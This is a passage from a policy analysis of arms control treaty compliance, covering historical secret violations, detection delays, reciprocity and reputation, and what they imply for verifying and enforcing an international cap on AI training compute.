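States' behaviour is also hard to interpret. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan treats it as a puzzle that the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Either game could produce this behaviour.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

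Because governments' preferences are hidden, researchers have studied how people race in controlled experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it.

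Unsafe choices also created a risk for the player who made them, because a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

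Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would help to explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. If the race was level and a player had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen unsafe development in that round.

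Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without adjusting for players' first choices. The effect also disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation.

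The players were individuals with little at stake, and they could not negotiate a treaty. A state has advisers, inspectors, allies and voters, and its decisions take months. The results are therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky choices than that governments do, though a president who has just heard that a rival is ahead may feel similar pressure. The experiment also could not show whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back, because a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, whereas in Gan's model a catastrophe destroys both countries.

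AI systems would not be a good substitute for the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and found that different models followed very different strategies. Presenting the same game differently could also change a model's choices.

The experiment leaves out secrecy as well. After every round, each player saw the opponent's choice and how far ahead or behind the opponent was, so a player could respond to an unsafe choice in the next round. A government might not learn of a rival's secret training run until it was too late to respond.

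## Secret violations of arms control treaties

In at least four cases over the past century, a government signed an arms control treaty, secretly built or tested what it prohibited, and lied when a rival asked about it. The managerial school holds that governments seldom mean to break their treaties, so these cases are among the hardest for it to explain.

| Treaty and violation | Began | Rival found out | Delay | Admission | What followed |
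| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty: the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, 17 percent too heavy | March 1930 | 1936 | 6 years | None while the treaty lasted | No penalty; the treaty expired in December 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention: the Soviet weapons programme | March 1975, when the treaty took effect | Suspicion in 1979–80; an insider's account in October 1989 | 4 to 5 years; 14½ years | 1992 | Visits to some laboratories, but not the main military ones |
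| ABM Treaty: the Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | 1 to 2 years | October 1989 | The radar came down |
| INF Treaty: Russia's 9M729 missile | About 2008 | By the end of 2011 | About 3 years | Never | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |

The dates are approximate, because a secret violation rarely has a clear first day.

### Overweight cruisers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty let them build any number of cruisers but limited each to 10,000 tons, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Because a ship's weight depends on what it carries, the negotiators defined a "standard displacement", which counted crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and spare water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, notes that no ship was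 ever in this condition. A rival therefore couldn't determine a ship's standard displacement by observing it at sea.

Italy declared that its four Zara-class cruisers displaced 10,000 tons, but they displaced between 11,326 and 11,712 because the navy wanted more armour than a 10,000-ton cruiser could carry. The treaty specified what to count, so ambiguity doesn't explain the excess. Incapacity doesn't explain it either, since a naval architect can misjudge a ship's weight by a few percent, but all four ships were 13 to 17 percent over. Britain learned of the excess only when the *Gorizia* had an accident in 1936 and put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. Japan cheated more extensively, and Naval Gazing considers its Mogami class probably the worst offender.

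The British had expected to miss violations of this size. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 paper in which the Admiralty accepted that spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage. The Admiralty considered these marginal because "large excess would be readily detected". Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so nobody could secretly add one. Naval Gazing concludes that despite the cheating, the treaty stopped an arms race and reduced spending on warships. The treaty ended because Japan openly gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

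### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned making or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. It did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop civilian medicines.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it could not prove anything. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent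 Russia, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes the process that the United States, Britain and Russia then set up to bring Russia into full compliance. The process broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

The rule was somewhat ambiguous. Roberts calls the line between permitted and prohibited work murky, especially in biology, because a laboratory developing a vaccine needs the germ that the vaccine is meant to protect against. But the laboratory doesn't need a factory that can produce anthrax by the tonne. The Soviet government also had control over the people responsible, since it employed them.

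Mistrust explains more. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too. If Soviet leaders believed this as well, they may have been in an assurance game, and access to American laboratories might have reassured them. But they may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans were doing.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

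The negotiators of the ABM Treaty overestimated how much warning they would have if either side cheated. They expected plenty, because a nationwide missile defence needed large radars, which took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) uses the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk to show this. The Soviet Union reportedly decided to build it in 1979, and construction began two or three years later. American intelligence did not notice it until July 1983, although one of its buildings would eventually stand 270 feet tall. Analysts had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia.

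Former Soviet officials say they first considered a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but that building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They admit knowing that the Krasnoyarsk site would break the treaty, but say they expected the United States to treat the violation as a technicality. US Defense Department officials rejected this explanation and thought the site was ideal for directing missile defences. Even if the explanation is true, the Soviet government knowingly broke the treaty to save money.

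The Soviet Union falsely claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and argued that nobody could judge whether it complied until it was switched on. From 1985 Soviet leaders relied less on this cover story and began to bargain. They offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international centre for space research. The United States turned down all three offers and insisted on demolition, which Gorbachev agreed to without conditions in September 1989. By February 1993 the taller building was down from 19 storeys to five.

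### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty prohibited ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed a country to test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had used this exception by first testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

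Russia began testing the missile in about 2008. American officials were concerned by the end of 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia began deploying the missile a few years later. It has always denied the violation, and in January 2019 it displayed a launcher and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres.

The exception for tests made the violation easier to hide, but the two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly rather than what the treaty meant. Incapacity doesn't explain the violation either, since the missile belonged to the Russian army. The treaty's inspectors might have made the work harder to conceal, but their mandate had ended in 2001. Koch and colleagues note that the negotiators had thought ten years of verification after the destruction of the old missiles would be enough.

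### What the managerial school can claim

Four violations in about ninety years is a small number. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined between 1961 and 2001, and finds that many states complied with much of what they had promised. But Koch and colleagues think that arms control agreements nobody violated are rare, although they admit that a study of violations is a skewed sample. The record is also skewed the other way, because it includes only the violations that somebody discovered. If the *Gorizia* had not needed repairs, Britain might not have learned its real weight for years.

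Some of the disputes did involve unclear rules. The Soviet Union argued that the American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty because they were outside American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars that the treaty had allowed to remain. Russia made a similar complaint under the INF Treaty, saying that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire prohibited cruise missiles. Each complaint had some basis in the treaty's text, and also gave Moscow, which was itself violating the treaty, something to bargain with.

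The Krasnoyarsk dispute is the best example for the managerial school. The United States raised it in the treaty's commission, then at ministerial level, then between heads of government, and the Soviet Union conceded after six years. Koch and colleagues, writing for an institute sceptical of arms control, call it the only success among the four disputes they studied. The others were with interwar Germany, Iraq and North Korea. They credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West.

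Penalties played little part. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, partly in response to Soviet violations, but he announced no measure specifically in response to the radar. In March 1987 the administration declared that compliance with past agreements was essential for any future ones, but it signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

So persuasion worked, but only after the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted something from the United States. There was also time for persuasion, because the radar was still unfinished when Gorbachev gave it up. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was already producing weapons while Britain and the United States could only suspect it.

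The Krasnoyarsk case is also evidence against Chayes and Chayes's view that a high chance of discovery deters cheating. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders expected the United States to find the radar and built it anyway, because they thought they could tolerate the American response.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that governments were paying too much attention to catching violations and too little to what they would do next. He made this argument in a 1960 study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Even a state that is certain it will be caught, he argued, will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

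Iklé considered four possible reactions to a violation. The weakest was condemnation by world opinion, because he thought people would forget the violation too quickly for this to do the violator much harm. The injured country could take political or economic measures, but it might decide that other policies mattered more than punishing something already done. It could rebuild its forces to where they would have been without the treaty, which he called restoration. Or it could go further and leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty.

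Iklé doubted that restoring the military balance after a violation would deter anyone, because the cheat would see it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the violation goes undetected, the cheat gets ahead, and if it is detected, both sides are back where they started. This is exactly right only for a state that gains nothing from the treaty. In Gan's example, a cheat whose rival restores the balance ends up with a payoff 1.5 lower than if it had complied. Restoration can therefore deter a government that values the agreement, but not one that signed it to slow down a rival. It also has to happen quickly, and Iklé expected democracies to find it hard to raise military spending in response to a violation that voters barely understood.

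The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published the study by Koch and colleagues, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States signed the INF Treaty during the Krasnoyarsk dispute, which fits this description. But it also publicly accused the Soviet Union year after year and refused every compromise on the radar, so it was unwilling to accept the violation even though it was reluctant to punish it.

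Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee. First, a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Second, the accuser has to convince other governments. In the 1980s the United States alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince other governments, which damaged its credibility in later disputes. If American intelligence concluded that a rival was secretly training a powerful AI model, other governments might ask for evidence that it could not share without exposing its sources.

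### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit their arms because unrestricted inspection is often unsafe, even for a state with nothing to hide. Inspectors looking for prohibited weapons may also learn how to attack a base or which defences are weak. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

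Their model shows how much openness deterrence requires. Suppose that in each period a secret programme has a probability λ of succeeding, in which case everyone sees the result. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors notice it with probability τ. Cheating costs *k*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than getting caught, and *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for complying. With δ as the discount factor, the state complies if

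δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. In an invented example, δ = 0.95, *S* = 4, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.1. If a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need a 34 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, they need a 96 percent chance. Faster weapons development thus requires much more intrusive inspection, which is more likely to expose other secrets.

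Iraq shows what can happen when the two conditions conflict. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory, so inspectors who checked either would learn how he protected himself. The CIA had already used inspection teams for spying. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but a state that turns inspectors away may be complying with the treaty.

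The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while protecting other military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later suggested opening a single Soviet missile factory to inspection, with a sensor at the exit that could detect prohibited missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides then accepted intrusive but limited inspections.

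### What a secret AI project would reveal

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors under an AI treaty would need to determine whether a state's declared data centres are doing what the state says they are, and whether it has any undeclared ones. The answers depend on the traces each activity leaves.

| Activity | Traces | What outsiders could learn |
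| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a large data centre | Chip purchases, construction, power supply, staff | That it exists, and roughly how much computing it could do |
| A large training run at a declared site | Power use, traffic between chips, computer logs | Whether the run matches what the state declared, once suitable devices exist |
| A large training run at an undeclared site | Chips missing from the records, power use, staff | That computing power is missing, though perhaps not where it is |
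| Training spread over many small sites | Much weaker signs at each site | Little, unless inspectors also monitor small sites |
| Research on better training methods | People and their notes | Little without an insider |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply is easier to monitor. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports this advice, because American satellites took a year or more to find it even though it was enormous and unusual. Nobody was looking in the right place, and a data centre would probably be harder to spot because it looks much more ordinary.

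Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for. The same chips can serve customers or train a prohibited model, just as the same factories in the 1920s could build airliners or bombers. Coe and Vaynman think this is one reason governments limited battleships but not aircraft. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma that states face when they want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

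Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence about what the chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soon. Violators will probably be able to defeat the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress on problems that were still open in 2025.

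These checks create the same conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A complete record of a training run could reveal a company's methods or let a rival copy the model, and a list of data centres would help anyone planning to attack them. The proposed solutions resemble the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. A chip might report only its general location. Inspectors might rerun part of a declared computation to check it, but this would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

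Computing is harder to monitor when it is spread across many sites. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to hide a large training run might divide it among smaller sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. This would make verification more expensive and intrusive, and would subject many businesses unrelated to frontier AI to monitoring.

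Research on training methods is harder still to detect, because a better method can consist of a few pages of code. Suppose that such research halves the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, 100 units of computation would produce a model that once took 800, so a laboratory could stay under a cap of 100 and still build a model that the cap was meant to prevent. Inspectors could confirm that the laboratory had complied without knowing how capable its models had become. Similarly, Pyke (2016) finds in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* that American intelligence between the wars judged Japanese industry accurately but made mistakes about Japanese technology and tactics.

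Insiders are the people most likely to expose secret research. Pasechnik gave Western governments proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme that satellites had not, and a defector revealed much of what Iraq had hidden after the 1991 Gulf War. But insiders can take a long time to come forward. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. If it averaged 10,000 staff, they had worked a combined 145,000 years under the treaty by the time Pasechnik defected. At a rate of one defection per 145,000 years of work, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would stay secret for 145 years on average. AI researchers may be much more likely to talk, since many of them can travel and change employers, whereas Soviet weapons scientists risked their lives by defecting and often knew only their own part of the work. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower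 programmes as unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

### Detection compared with the past

Gan's model gives a rough idea of whether discovery at the historical pace would be fast enough to deter a secret programme. With a response window of 12 months, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance that the other side discovers the programme in time. The table uses the discovery delay in each historical case as the average delay for a similar AI project, with 18 months for Krasnoyarsk.

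| Average time to discovery | Historical case | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | Krasnoyarsk radar | 49% |
| 3 years | 9M729 missile | 28% |
| 6 years | *Gorizia* | 15% |
| 14½ years | Soviet biological weapons, to the insider's account | 7% |

A single case is poor evidence of an average, but the differences are large. Only the radar, the most visible of the four, exceeds the 32 percent needed, and that assumes governments respond immediately. If they took six months to agree on what they had found and how to respond, they would have to discover the violation within the first six months, and the chance of that is only 28 percent.

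Discovery could be much faster at a declared data centre with working sensors. A training run lasting several months might show up in the power and traffic records before it finished, and inspectors could report it within days. Most of the delay would then come from governments deciding what to do. American agencies agreed from the start that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit it.

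## Reciprocity and reputation

A government that has decided a rival is cheating can respond in two ways without going to a court or an international body. It can stop complying too, which is reciprocity. It can also trust the violator less in later negotiations, and if other governments do the same, the violator's reputation suffers. Both the managerial and enforcement schools rely on these penalties.

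### What the law allows

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a state to stop performing a treaty in response to another party's breach only if the breach is "material". A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A late report would not normally qualify. If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

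The rule is stricter for treaties with more than two parties. If the other parties all agree, they can terminate or suspend the treaty. A state acting alone can only suspend it, and must show that the breach either specially affected it or radically changes the position of every party. The second ground suits disarmament treaties, because a state that has given up its weapons can't wait for everyone's consent once another member rearms. A cap on training compute would probably fall under it too. If China seriously violated the cap, the United States could suspend its own obligations entirely, although members that had done nothing wrong would then face two unrestrained programmes instead of one.

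Article 60 makes an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a government can't mistreat prisoners just because its enemy does. The convention also requires a state to notify the other parties and wait three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. Three months is a quarter of the 12-month response window in Gan's example. Negotiators of an AI treaty could write a faster procedure into the text, because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

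### When the threat of reciprocity works

A legal right to respond deters violations only if the other party can detect the violation, hurt the violator by responding, and do so without too much harm to itself. The first condition is hard to meet, since past violations often went unnoticed for years. The second fails if the violator keeps receiving the treaty's benefits or never wanted them. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, gives the example of human rights, where no government could credibly threaten to abuse its own citizens in response to another government's abuse of theirs.

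Thompson also models the third condition. A state that punishes a violation suffers a material loss, and a political loss too if other governments think it is acting selfishly. It will punish only if it would lose more by ignoring the violation than it would from both losses combined. Suppose a country would lose 10 by ignoring a violation, and 6 in money plus 5 in damaged relations by responding. It will do nothing, because responding would lose it 11. If its allies accept that the response is justified, it would lose only the 6, so it will respond. Thompson is writing about sanctions in general, but the same calculation applies to a country deciding whether to suspend a treaty.

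### How reputation is supposed to work

The American law professor Andrew Guzman has done the most to explain how reputation could enforce treaties among selfish states. He argues in *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) that a good reputation is valuable because it makes a state's promises more credible, so other states give more in return for them. Suppose a promise is worth 100 to a treaty partner if the state keeps it and nothing otherwise. A partner who thinks there is a 90 percent chance the state will keep it would concede up to 90 in exchange. If the state violated another treaty and the partner's estimate fell to 60 percent, the partner would concede at most 60, and the state would get less in every later agreement of this kind.

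In Guzman's model, a state's reputation is the largest sacrifice that others expect it to make to keep its word. Suppose this is 10 for a trusted state and 4 for a distrusted one, and each could gain 7 by breaking a treaty. Other governments expect the trusted state to comply, so it loses reputation if it doesn't. They expect the distrusted state to cheat, so it gains reputation by complying. An action that everyone expected does not affect a state's reputation, so Iceland would not improve its own by promising not to invade Lesotho and keeping that promise.

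At the other extreme of the model, where cheating would gain either state 50, other governments expect both to cheat, so neither loses any reputation by doing so. Guzman accepts this awkward result. Reputation only adds some weight in favour of compliance, and other considerations outweigh it more often in national security than in trade.

### Different reputations and changing governments

Downs and Jones (2002) object in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation cared only about the record that affected them. Similarly, NATO countries fought Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia together while quarrelling over trade in bananas.

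Downs and Jones argue that a violation should lower trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of events make both agreements hard to keep and the violator values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A recession that leads a government to raise tariffs may also endanger its other trade agreements, but it gives little reason to doubt that the government would keep a weapons treaty. A state that abandons a minor ally has not shown that it would abandon a major one. Small states therefore have the most to fear when a partner breaks its promises, and reputation protects powerful states best.

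Guzman replies that separate reputations can make violations more damaging to the violator in some fields. If a country's record on trade depends only on what it does in trade, each breach there does more damage to that record. This is a fair answer for fields with frequent negotiations and many partners, but it helps less where a state signs one important treaty every ten or twenty years.

In *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), the legal scholar Rachel Brewster questions whether the reputation belongs to the state. She points out that governments decide whether to comply, and they don't expect to last as long as the state does. Suppose that a violation would lose a country 30 units of benefit a year for ten years. A leader who expects to leave office in two years and cares only about that time would count 60 of the 300 units. Dictators may also have short horizons if they fear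 a coup.

A change of government can also make the past a poor guide. Brewster discusses how the treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay under President George W. Bush damaged America's reputation. If foreign governments blamed Bush's policies, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, repairing it would take several elections. If they blamed the powers that the constitution gives any president in wartime, no single administration had much reputation to lose or could do much to repair the damage.

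Brewster also complains that Guzman's theory, as he developed it in a later book, is hard to prove wrong. If reputation can be given any weight after the event, the theory can explain any decision. For example, when President Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002, in violation of world trade law, the theory could support the conclusion that the damage to America's reputation was very large or that it was close to zero.

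These objections narrow Guzman's account without refuting it. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, cites research showing that countries that keep their alliance promises attract more partners and get better terms. But a country looking for an ally can often choose among several, while a country that wants to limit a rival's nuclear weapons has to negotiate with that rival, however often the rival has cheated.

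### The end of the INF Treaty

Russia's secret development of the 9M729 missile gave the United States grounds for suspending the INF Treaty. In December 2018 the Trump administration declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. NATO's foreign ministers supported the finding, which made it politically easier to respond. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations in return. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

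The threat of reciprocity had been weak for years before this. When the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, it had no missile of the prohibited type ready to deploy, so Russia had little to fear from an early end to the treaty. Russia also may not have wanted to keep the treaty, in which case the threat of ending it could do little to restrain Russia. In 2007 President Putin had told American officials that Russia would find it difficult to stay in unless other countries accepted the same limits.

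The United States had its own reasons for leaving. China was not a party and had built a large force of missiles in the prohibited range. Some American officials wanted to match that force, but the treaty barred them from doing so with land-based missiles. It is therefore hard to tell how far the United States withdrew to penalize Russia's violation and how far it used the violation as a convenient reason to leave. Either way, Russia kept the missile. In 2024, the United States sent a launcher for formerly prohibited missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

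Russia's reputation seems to have suffered little in the next negotiation. In February 2021 the United States agreed to extend New START, the remaining treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for five years without changing its terms. Downs and Jones could argue that Russia valued New START more than the INF Treaty, so cheating on the INF Treaty revealed little about whether it would comply with New START. Brewster could point to the change of government in Washington. The Trump administration had demanded a freeze on all warheads in exchange for an extension, and President Biden dropped the demand within two weeks of taking office. A defender of Guzman might reply that Trump's tougher terms were the reputational penalty, but that reply would illustrate Brewster's complaint about the theory.

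### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged detailed data every six months. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but Russia said it would stay within the limits.

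The United States responded by withholding roughly what Russia was withholding. It stopped providing the six-monthly data in March. In June it stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were, stopped sharing data from flight tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Like Russia, it stayed within the treaty's limits. The State Department described these steps as countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance. The law on countermeasures, which is separate from Article 60, lets an injured state temporarily withhold something it owes to persuade the violator to comply, while the treaty remains in force.

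Russia did not let the inspectors back in. The American response probably hurt Russia less than Russia's suspension hurt the United States, because so much information about American forces is already public. Putin's complaint was also about the war in Ukraine, which the United States could not settle by withholding missile data.

The limits on weapons lasted better than the inspections. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but it was confident that Russia had not exceeded it by a large number. Both countries had spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles, so each could have answered a large violation fairly quickly. Reciprocity may therefore have protected the limits while failing to restore the inspections. Perhaps neither country wanted many more deployed warheads during those years, either.

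New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

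In July, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States was ready to load some of its spare warheads and convert aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though it had not yet spoken of directly increasing its warheads (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Mamrov was reporting for Russian state television, which has an interest in blaming Washington. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun at the end of September (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that is much less than agreeing on numbers.

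Reciprocity did not restore compliance with either the INF Treaty or New START. It ended the INF Treaty, while the American countermeasures under New START did not change the date that treaty expired. In both cases, the Russian government had already decided it could do without the benefits it stood to lose.

### Resuming AI development as a penalty

If a country violated a cap on training compute, the obvious reciprocal penalty would be for the others to resume training. This would usually hurt the violator, which would lose the benefits of mutual restraint, but it would also increase the risk the cap was meant to reduce. In Gan's example, the injured country would have to double the risk of catastrophe, from 20 to 40 percent, to punish its rival.

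A country would carry out its threat to resume development only if it preferred racing to being left behind. In the example it does, but only by 0.4. The political damage Thompson describes, here to the country's relations with its allies, could easily exceed that, and the country would then do better to let the violation go. Public evidence of the violation would therefore make the threat more believable, because allies would be less likely to think the country was using the violation as an excuse to race.

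The threat also depends on being able to restart quickly. A country that has sold its chips and let its researchers move to other jobs may need many months to resume, and by then the violator could be too far ahead to care. So a government that wants its threat believed will keep the chips, the power supply and the staff ready. But it would need the same things for a breakout of its own, and its rival can't easily tell which purpose they serve.

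A limited response would be more believable than a full restart because it would be less dangerous. Suppose the cap is 100 units and a country trains a model with 130. The treaty could let each of the other parties carry out one inspected run of 130 units, after which the cap would apply again. This would remove much of the violator's advantage without starting an open race. It would work less well for a violation of 1,000 units, because a matching run might be as dangerous as the one the treaty was meant to prevent.

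Governments might also find it hard to make a restart last the right length of time. Very long punishments are not credible, as Downs and Jones explain with the example of oil producers that agree to end their production limits forever if one of them cheats. After a while, the cheater can say that it has already lost more than it gained, and that everyone would benefit from restoring the limits. The others have good reason to agree. A government planning to violate an AI treaty could expect the others to let it return in the same way, especially if racing frightened everyone.

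But a restart might become permanent. The United States could have resumed sending data to Russia within days, whereas a country can't undo a training run. It could delete the model, but its engineers would remember what they had learned, and its rival might suspect that a copy remained. AI companies would also have hired people and signed contracts, and would lobby against stopping again. A restart in response to a false alarm could therefore do lasting damage to an agreement that nobody had violated.

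Governments looking for a safer response might copy the American countermeasures under New START by suspending inspections or withholding data. This would not directly increase the danger from AI, but it would make the next violation harder to detect. After New START inspections ended, the United States and Russia could still watch each other's missile bases by satellite. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so rivals that stopped sharing data about AI would be much less able to tell whether the cap still held.

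### Reputation against a decisive lead

Damaging a violator's reputation is safer than restarting training in retaliation, because it doesn't require anyone to train a dangerous model. But if a secret lead in AI looked decisive, Guzman's own model of reputation implies that other governments would expect a rival to cheat to gain it, and would learn little about the rival's reliability when it did. They would also have known this during the negotiations, and might have refused to sign without other safeguards.

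A country with a decisive lead would also have less use for a good reputation. The value of being trusted comes from later agreements, and a government that could dictate terms would not need to bargain for them. A simple extension of Gan's example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a violator loses *L* through its reputation. If it suffers this loss only when the breakout fails, the chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating is

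(T − C) / (T − R + *L*).

If it suffers the loss whether or not the breakout succeeds, the required chance is

(T − C − *L*) / (T − R),

or zero once *L* is at least as large as T − C.

| Reputational loss, *L* | Discovery needed if only a failed violator pays | Discovery needed if every violator pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 24% | None |
| 1.5 | 19% | None |

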